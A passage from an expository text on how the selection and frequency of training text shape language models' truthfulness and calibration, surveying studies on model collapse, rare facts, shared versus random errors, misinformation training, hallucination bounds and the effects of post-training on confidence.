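In those chains the model stays the same, but a different problem arises if each new model learns from the last one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that rare cases disappear first. Suppose a claim appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them contains the claim is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens, neither the successor nor any model after it has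 an example to learn from. A claim that appears in one of every 100 documents is practically certain to survive the same step.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment in which a small language model was retrained repeatedly, each version on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round made the damage much smaller.

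Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers don't discard their old data each time they train a model. They proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error after n rounds is n times the first round's if each round's data replaces the last, but never more than about 1.64 times if all the data accumulates. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its noise matters less. Their experiments with small language models showed the same pattern.

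The web is closer to the second case, since old pages stay in the archives and people continue to write new ones. At today's levels, AI text mostly dilutes a rare truth. If 24 percent of pages came from AI and none of them mentioned a claim, the claim's share of all pages would fall by 24 percent, for example from one in 10,000 to about one in 13,000. Most of the filters cause a much larger loss. But the loss from AI text stays this small only if the original text is kept. The publishers have demanded that Common Crawl delete its archive, and whatever the legal merits, doing so would remove some of the best of that text.

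Variety can also disappear without retraining. Dustin Wright and colleagues, in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2025), asked 27 models about 155 topics, many of them tied to particular countries, in 200 different wordings. They split the answers into separate claims, grouped those that meant the same thing, and measured how varied the claims were. Nearly every model gave a narrower range of claims than a basic web search. Newer models gave more varied claims than older ones, and smaller models more varied claims than larger ones. Letting a model search for documents also increased variety, though less for some countries than for others. A wider range of claims can include more false ones, so the search results were not necessarily more truthful. But if people fill their web pages with these answers, the next crawl will collect more pages on each topic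 and fewer different claims per page.

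## Whether models learn the commonest version or the true one

Many true claims appear in the training text less often than false versions of them. A model might repeat claims about as often as they appear in that text, and the first studies suggested that models did roughly that. Newer experiments show that models can favour a true answer over equally common false ones, mainly when the errors differ from one another rather than repeating the same mistake.

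### Popular falsehoods and rare facts

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They called a model's answer an imitative falsehood if it was false but likely given the training text. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered truthfully 58 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a person with internet access. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. When asked about the mirror, the largest GPT-3 said you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

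The scoring explains part of this trend, because "no comment" counted as truthful and small models were often too vague to be wrong. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness doesn't help, and they did better on ordinary trivia in the same format. Lin and colleagues also chose 437 of the questions by discarding any that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, so that model was bound to score poorly on them. But a family of models not used in this selection showed the same trend, which suggests that the misconceptions were at least partly responsible.

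Larger models are not always less truthful. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 models that had not been post-trained. Below about 3.5 billion parameters, models that reasoned better tended to be less truthful, and above that size the two abilities improved together. The turning point varies between model families and is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the GPT-3 model that did so badly in 2021 was far above the turning point. High scores from current models on the original questions would be hard to interpret, because the answers have been online for five years and may be in the training text.

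Frequency also had a strong effect on ordinary facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how well a corpus covered a question by counting the relevant documents. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. As the count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 percent to more than 55 percent. People who could read the relevant page did best on the questions about rare facts, so the model did worse on those questions not simply because they were harder.

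To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many such documents before the deletion. Combining corpora would not have helped much, because the same facts were rare in all of them. Rank correlations between document counts in five corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, as one would expect if most facts become rare before any developer starts collecting text.

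Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have done much better than that estimate suggests. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and separated storing a fact from recalling it. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four questions about the fact without the passage.

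| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain from reasoning before answering | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

For these facts, rarity mainly makes recall harder. But even an obscure Wikipedia page is an easy case, because developers nearly always include Wikipedia in training data, often more than once. A gardener's report on one forum is much rarer. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall still depends on how often a topic appears. The next section covers a lower bound on how often some models must be wrong about the rarest facts.

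Errors about obscure subjects are also hard to detect. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles written by GPT-5-mini. As the subjects moved further from the starting point, the share of claims that could be confirmed fell from 94 to 56 percent. Almost all of the rest could not be checked, and fewer than 2 percent were demonstrably false. A myth that most websites repeat may also pass a check against the web.

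In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on rare facts about which sources disagree. They searched pages that a widely used quality filter would discard and wrote 1,094 questions, each with two documented answers. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52.4 percent of the time and only one 45.3 percent of the time.

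Models were more likely to give both answers when the less common one appeared in more documents. The number of documents with the more common answer mostly predicted whether a model could answer at all. These are associations. Pan and colleagues counted documents in a public corpus because most developers do not disclose their own. The test also scores completeness rather than truth. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, so a model that gave only the 26th as her date of birth would lose marks even though its answer was correct.

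### How text can favour the truth

A model will learn to distinguish true claims from false ones only if doing so helps it predict text. It can help if false statements cluster, so that a page with one false statement is more likely to contain others. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) measured this clustering in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled 71,274 mentions of events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1 percent were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09 percent of the time, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance. So if one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is also false rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent.

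This is indirect evidence about false claims, because the labels record whether the article says an event happened. "The strike did not take place" counts as a false mention even if the sentence is accurate.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how much a model could gain from such clusters. Suppose that claims come in pairs. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random picks from a very large number A of possible answers. A model that ignores the first claim can do no better than give the true answer a probability of ρ for the second and spread the rest over the errors. Its average penalty is

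−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/A)

A model that can tell from the first claim which kind of pair it is reading has no penalty on true pairs and a penalty of ln A on false ones, an average of (1 − ρ) ln A. Subtracting this leaves the gain:

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The gain is largest, at 0.69, when half of the pairs are true. It is only 0.056 when 99 percent are true, but small models trained on data of this kind still learned to tell true pairs from false ones. They memorised the facts first and developed an internal signal separating the two much later. False context also affects Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct answer for a similar statement was about a quarter of what it was after true sentences.

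In this invented world, though, the true answer is also the most common one for each subject. Clusters can help a model recognise an unreliable page by its other mistakes, but they are less useful against a popular myth, which can appear on pages with few other mistakes. The eggshell myth, for example, appears in lists of garden tips that are otherwise quite sensible.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose that 100 web pages give the year in which a village built its bridge. Forty give the right year, 1874, and the other 60 are spread evenly over 20 wrong years, with three pages each. Most of the pages are wrong, but 1874 is about 13 times as common as any other year. A model that only reproduces frequencies, regardless of which year is true, will give 1874 a probability of 0.4 and each wrong year 0.03, so its most likely answer is correct. If the 60 pages had all copied one misprint, 1847,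 the same model's most likely answer would be 1847.

### Each problem once right and once wrong

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether models do more than reproduce frequencies by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all used the same false rule, such as multiplying out a(b + c) as ab + c.

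The usual test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one and checks which the model finds more likely. This test favours the truth when errors vary. If there are 12 possible errors, a model that reproduces frequencies gives the correct answer 0.5 and each error about 0.04, so the correct answer wins every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have produced:

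share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(error 1) + … + P(error N))

A model that only reproduces frequencies scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | Comparisons won against a random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 71.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 84.1% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 89.2% |
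| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 87.4% |

The largest model assigned 59.0 percent of the probability to the correct answer against random errors, so it did more than reproduce frequencies. On a second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, the figure was 59.4 percent. But the advantage is much smaller than it appears from the last column.

The low shares for smaller models do not mean that they favored errors, because a small model that cannot yet do arithmetic reliably gives some probability to answers that were not in its training data. Even after training on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for the largest.

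No model in the table favoured true solutions over those that followed a single false rule. The shares are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the largest model's share was 49.3 percent. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, with 54.5 to 56.8 percent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 percent against one false rule. He also trained models on Wikipedia text after consistently replacing "France" with "Japan", "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on in half the paragraphs. These models favoured the original version of a new paragraph 46 to 49 percent of the time.

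Wrong solutions that outnumber correct ones affect models whether the errors are random or all follow one rule, but to different degrees. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36.1 percent of the time, while a model that reproduced frequencies would have given it 20 percent of the time. When the wrong solutions all followed one rule and made up 80 percent of the corpus, the smallest model favoured the false answer in 90 percent of comparisons.

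Krestnikov had expected compression to explain the contrast. A model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. One set of rules generates all the correct answers, and one false rule generates all the consistent errors, so both take few bits to store. Random errors take many bits because the model has to memorise each one. If this is why random errors lose to correct answers, more complicated false rules should also lose more often than simple ones.

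Krestnikov tested this in two ways, and neither supported it. In the first test he mixed up to ten false rules and assigned one to each problem at random. The correct answer won 47 percent of comparisons with one rule and 90 percent with ten, but its share of the probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 percent. The comparisons had improved only because the errors were more spread out. In the second test a single false rule added a number from a stored table, which had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. The largest model gave the correct answer 55.6 percent of the probability with one entry and 51.3 percent with 64, although the compression account predicts a rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, which had been central to the first version of his paper.

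The one-entry table, a rule that always adds the same number, was also an exception to Krestnikov's main finding. The rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct answer got more than half of the probability at every model size. The rule changed only the first multiplication and left the later steps correct. Consistency alone therefore does not determine whether an error survives, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the result.

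Predictability may matter more. In a further experiment, one visible digit in each problem determined which of about ten errors appeared. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and the correct answer's share fell to between 43 and 45 percent. The models may just have been less sure of the arithmetic, without believing the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had a 65 percent share when compared with only the error that the digit selected.

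All of these models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual because a model that has learned to factor can work out the right answer to a new problem. No general rule implies that a village built its bridge in 1874, so correct answers may have a smaller advantage over random errors when the facts are isolated.

### What is true and what sounds true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested larger models trained on real text, using versions of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters saved at many points during pretraining. Each prompt began with correctly labelled examples of obviously true or false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". A model could infer from these examples that it should judge whether a claim is true, or only whether it sounds true. Each prompt ended with a new claim to judge, either one of 287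 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or one of 277 misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles.

During training, the models switched repeatedly between judging what is true and judging what sounds true. A separate arithmetic test, in which the examples made it easy to continue a sequence instead of doing the sum, shows how abrupt such switches can be. The larger model got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining. A single extra training step barely changed the answers, so the swings were not just noise from one update to the next. Averaging five saved versions of the model reduced but did not eliminate the swings on tests of this kind.

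Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for limited room in the network, and that the most recent training text determines which one the model uses. The arithmetic test provides some evidence for this, since selecting the training text made the results more stable. If the same applies to misconceptions, a model could contain both the truth and the myth, and which one it gives might depend partly on when training stopped.

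Larger models did better overall, though they still switched on harder tasks. The prompts were also designed to elicit mistakes, and the truth test covered only models without post-training, so the test is poor evidence of how often a finished chatbot repeats a misconception.

### False documents and later decisions

A model can repeat a false claim when asked and still make little use of it elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models further on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements for each country whose capital they changed. They trained matching models with true statements in the same positions. In direct tests, the models trained on false statements chose the false capital 95.8 to 100 percent of the time.

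Each model then played a game with eight city cards. It answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cards contained the capital, and a fixed rule picked the card that best fitted its answers. After false training, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. The rule can correct any single wrong answer, which probably accounts for part of the difference. False training also lowered overall accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points, partly because a mixture of answers based on the true and false capitals could lead the rule to pick a third city.

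Correcting a model's facts did not always correct its decisions. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false statements in place of the true ones, then retrained it on true statements until it preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct tests. It then picked the right card only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A model with the same retraining but no false training picked it 88.4 percent of the time. When they instead added the false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the corrected model picked the right card 82.7 percent of the time.

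They also used misinformation that people had actually spread. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people, but charged only 24 over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately. Facebook users falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. After a model was trained on 100 passages from such posts, 15 of its 36 answers included the claim that police had arrested people for arson. The claim appeared in three of 36 answers after training on corrected posts, and in one of 36 after training on neutral text.

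Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the figure of 183. Others told the same story with a different number (133, 18 or 13), as happens in many human retellings, so checking only for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that mentioned "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58 percent of answers even when they gave the correct figure of 24, while passages that gave 183 but correctly described charges never led to it.

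### Errors that people share

None of these experiments measured how human transmission biases affect a model's beliefs, so the connection is inferred from the kinds of error those biases tend to produce. Typing mistakes and misremembered dates vary from page to page, like Krestnikov's random errors, so they should partly cancel. Transmission biases push many people towards the same error. Retellers drop the same qualification or turn the same ambiguous man into a thief, and hundreds of pages repeat a famous source's mistake in the same form. Unpublished null results also distort the record in a consistent direction. Krestnikov's models mostly failed to filter shared, consistent errors like these, which on the web can also outnumber the truth.

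This comparison may be too pessimistic about some myths. In Krestnikov's main experiments, a false rule rarely conflicted with anything else in the corpus. When he added tasks that checked one kind of problem against another, his largest model favored the correct answer in 60.5 percent of comparisons, up from 51.4 percent. He did not measure the correct answer's share of the probability, so part of that gain could come from the flaw in the comparisons. Still, it makes sense that contradictions would help. A model could learn from the garden trials and reports of slugs crawling over eggshells that contradict the eggshell myth, but very little written text contradicts a false impression of how often a hair dye burns people.

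## What selection does to a model's confidence

A wrong answer does less harm if the model marks it as uncertain, because the user then has a reason to check it. But a model that learns its confidence from text will be most confident in whatever most pages repeat, including myths.

### Measuring confidence

Written as a formula, the earlier definition of calibration is that, for every level of confidence c,

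P(answer is correct | confidence = c) = c

Calibration describes a large set of answers rather than any single one, and it is separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that is always 70 percent confident and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

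To measure calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and count the correct ones in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 95% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the first and last columns, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.105.

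The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − y)²

A lower score is better. The model in the table scores 0.205, which is worse than the 0.197 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of 73 percent, its overall accuracy. Its confidence still contains information, since the answers it was surer of were right more often. If it had assigned 60, 70 and 80 percent to the three groups, it would have scored 0.191, which is better than the constant forecast.

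AUROC measures this ability to rank. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so guessing scores 0.5. The model in the table scores 0.60. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so a model can score well even if its percentages are badly wrong.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer, the percentage it states when asked, or how much it hedges, and these measures can give different results. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error of 0.59 for the percentages that chat models stated and 0.41 for the probabilities they gave to the words of their answers.

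### Calibrated to text or to the world

Pretraining pushes a model's confidence in an answer to match how often the text gives that answer, whether or not it is true. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose that whenever a model assigns an answer a probability of 70 percent, counting all the ways of wording it, only 60 percent of the texts continue with that answer. Lowering the probability of those wordings would reduce the training loss, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer.

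Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to each question, having another model group them by meaning, and taking the fraction of answers in the largest group as the confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated on four sets of questions when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held across model families and for sizes from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

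The answer keys in these tests presumably agree with most of what people have written on the subjects, so calibration to text and calibration to the world come to much the same thing. Selection separates them. Suppose that a share p of informed observers hold one version of a claim and the rest hold a rival version. If people write up the first version k times as readily, for reasons unrelated to its truth, its share of the text, q, satisfies

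q / (1 − q) = k × p / (1 − p)

A version's odds in text are k times its odds among observers. If a version makes up 90 percent of the text, its odds there are 9. With k = 5, its odds among observers are 9/5 = 1.8, so about 64 percent of them hold it, but a model calibrated to the text would be 90 percent confident in it. With k = 9, half of the observers would hold it, and with k = 20, only 31 percent would.

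Such values of k are not extreme. In the earlier model of retelling, 20 rounds with a 10 percent disadvantage in each give a k of about 8. Among the TESS experiments, strong results were published about three times as often as null results, which corresponds to a k of about 3.

The calculation assumes that there are only two versions, k is the same for all writers, each passage comes from a different observer, and nobody alters the claim. The 64 percent is a share of people, not the probability that they are right. The strength of this majority as evidence depends on how reliable and independent its members are, as with the eleven sources earlier.

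### Facts that appear only once

Models would make confident errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true and nobody had favoured one claim over another. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for "arbitrary facts", which no rule can predict, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood that a model generates.

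The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how likely the next item in a sample is to be one that has not appeared before. The probability is roughly the share of the sample made up of items that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20 percent of further mentions would be of birthdays that the corpus does not contain.

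A model has no way to work out those birthdays. A calibrated one would spread its probability over the whole year, and since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, almost any date it produced would be wrong. For at least 99 percent of possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

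Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration means a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in text. The bound assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that all of these facts are true, and that the unseen claims are equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern, and the bound does not apply. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption that unseen claims are equally likely to come up, the bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large compared with the number of unseen claims.

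Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their bound for arbitrary facts, which also holds with at least 99 percent probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of those examples whose question appears with an answer only once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model is to the text. For the birthdays, s is 0.2, E is 364 and N is 100 million, so the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18 percent for a calibrated model. With only 10,000 examples, the third term would be about 0.9, making the bound negative and therefore uninformative. They also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about s, so with enough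 examples the bound is nearly exact.

A model could memorise every fact that appears once and get them all right. Those facts matter because their number indicates how many others are missing. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) report results consistent with the theory, both in simple models that predict each word from the previous few and in language models that learned facts from a prompt.

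This problem is separate from selection, since both proofs assume a corpus without errors. But selection affects how well the estimate works. Both bounds weight facts by how often they come up in text. If nobody in a village posts anything, thousands of facts about it can be missing without raising the share of facts that appear only once. Copying distorts the estimate too. If every page in a corpus had one copy, no fact would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero, though just as many facts would be missing. The proofs rule this out by assuming training examples are independent, which web pages are not.

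### What post-training changes

These bounds do not make hallucination inevitable for a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would be badly calibrated to text, where people rarely say what they don't know.

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed mark each answer right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right improves the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is nine points at a threshold of 90 percent. A guess that is right with probability p would then earn p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points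 on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t.

Most of the evidence suggests that post-training makes calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed good calibration on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and clearly worse calibration afterwards. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were not reliably calibrated. Base models weren't either when they reasoned step by step before answering, probably because a model can't predict its answer until it has done the reasoning.

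Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. They found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after post-training, counting a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95 percent. They also traced the change at each stage of post-training for a version of Llama 3.1 whose intermediate stages are public. The last column here is calculated from their figures.

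| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferences | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

After post-training, confident errors became nearly 14 times as common, and confident correct answers almost four times as common. A calibrated model can be wrong on up to 5 percent of the answers it gives with at least 95 percent confidence. The base model was within that limit, but the post-trained model was well over it. The paper gives three different counts for the same base model, and its tables conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so the direction of the change in confident errors is more reliable than its size.

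The kind of post-training also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) found that, on math problems, training on example solutions gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early, while reinforcement learning gave the best signal for choosing among several attempts. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of models' overconfidence to how they assess their own answers.

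Outsiders know little about the calibration of the newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Forecasting biology experiments

Scientific hypotheses are a good way to test how publication bias affects a model's confidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) collected hypotheses about how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants influence human traits. A measurement had already settled each hypothesis. The models saw 2 to 16 related results, but not that measurement, and stated the probability that the measurement supported the hypothesis.

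The researchers used 96,000 hypotheses to train a small open model, Qwen3, and another 6,000, half of them true, to test all the models. The last column shows the score after rescaling, which corrects a model's probabilities with a simple curve fitted to known outcomes in the same field.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | |
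| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.75 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.66 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3 after training on outcomes | 0.82 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

The two frontier models ranked the hypotheses much better than chance but scored slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent. Rescaling their probabilities greatly improved the scores, so most of the error came from the size of the probabilities.

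The probabilities were mostly too low, so bias toward positive results does not explain the finding by itself. A literature full of successes might lead a model to expect success, as in the earlier example of a hundred hypotheses, but that would make its probabilities too high.

The test's design explains at least part of the apparent underconfidence. In the first two fields, only 9 or 10 percent of all measurements are positive. Suppose a model has learned this rate, and the related results it is given multiply the odds by four. Starting from odds of one to nine, it should assign a probability of 31 percent. In a test where half the hypotheses are true, the same evidence should lead to 80 percent. Choosing equal numbers of true and false hypotheses multiplied the odds by nine, as a k of 9 does in the formula for selection, and made a model with accurate knowledge of biology look underconfident.

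The pattern across fields fits this explanation. On a measure similar to ECE, Claude Opus 5 had errors of 0.33 and 0.31 in the two fields where positive results are rare. Its error was only 0.08 in the third, which uses a catalogue of published genetic associations that contains few negatives. But telling models to start from 50 percent improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so base rates may not fully explain the errors. The test is also weak evidence about publication bias, because the models were given data and the first two fields draw on large screens that record both positive and negative results.

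Training on outcomes helped. Igoe and colleagues also trained versions on two fields and tested them on the third, and these kept 58 to 86 percent of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. By design, half the hypotheses in each field were true, so the models may have learned little more than to centre their forecasts on 50 percent. Both training and rescaling require known outcomes, which are scarce for poorly documented subjects.

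### Tests made of well-documented facts

Test writers need an answer key, so they choose facts that somebody has documented. This selection can hide poor calibration. Suppose a test has 950 questions about well-documented facts and 50 about poorly documented ones, and a model answers all of them with 90 percent confidence. If it gets 92 percent of the first group right and 50 percent of the second, its overall accuracy is 89.9 percent. It looks almost perfectly calibrated, but it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the poorly documented facts.

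The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is little reassurance here because they assume that pretraining has fitted the subject of each test well. They consider this plausible when the subject makes up a reasonable share of the training text.

Several studies have found that models are less well calibrated on rare subjects than on common ones. *I-CALM* (2026) found this gap between common and rare facts for GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models recommended Amazon products, some of which were not in the catalogue. When the user's target product was obscure rather than popular, the share of real products fell from 52 to 28 percent for a Mistral model and from 50 to 40 percent for a Claude model, but average confidence hardly changed. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model had an expected calibration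 error of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on extremely rare ones.

Familiar names may add to models' overconfidence. According to *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models answering multiple-choice questions had an average confidence of 54 to 59 percent whether they picked an obscure name or a popular one. They were right 45 percent of the time when they picked an obscure name and 3 percent when they picked a popular one. Accuracy that low suggests that the questions used popular names mainly as wrong answers, so it shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use. When the right answer was "none of the above", models chose it 11 percent of the time and the most popular name 34 percent.

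These comparisons do not establish that selection caused the overconfidence. A model whose confidence barely varies will look more overconfident on any harder set of questions, whatever makes them hard. A fairer test would match rare and common questions by difficulty. The models' confidence was also sometimes informative on rare subjects. In the study of rare diseases, the percentages that the 32-billion-parameter model stated for the rarest cases were much too high, but they were usually higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones (AUROC 0.91). The probabilities of its wording tended to be higher for wrong answers (AUROC 0.36).

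Even the rarest subjects in these tests are documented somewhere. The diseases are in a medical database, and the real products are in a shop's catalogue. Researchers would first have to collect the answers from people to test a model's confidence about absent truths. Misweighted truths are easier to test. For example, researchers could compare a model's estimate of how often a commuter train runs late, and its confidence in that estimate, with the railway's log.

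## How much truth can be recovered from text alone

Suppose a million people take a new drug, 10 percent of them get a rash, and a tenth of those with a rash write about it online. Then 10,000 people post about a rash. The same number would post if only 1 percent got a rash and all of them wrote about it. If the posts read alike in both cases, neither a person nor a language model of any size can tell from them how common the rash is.

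More text of the same kind doesn't help. With 100 million patients, each world would produce a million posts. The economist Charles Manski calls this an identification problem, which he distinguishes from the imprecision of a small sample in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026). More data reduces imprecision, but an identification problem remains until somebody collects better data.

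Companies face the same problem when they judge a chatbot by its users' ratings. Suppose that users rate 50 out of 1,000 answers, 20 positively and 30 negatively. If 40 percent of all the answers were good, satisfied and dissatisfied users each left a rating 5 percent of the time. If 80 percent were good, satisfied users left one 2.5 percent of the time and dissatisfied users 15 percent. Both explanations fit the ratings exactly. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) points out that such data give two equations for three unknowns: the share of good answers and the two response rates. One of the paper's models starts from the guess that dissatisfied users respond about 2.5 times as often. That guess may be reasonable, but it doesn't come from the ratings, and in this example it would make 62.5 percent of the answers good.

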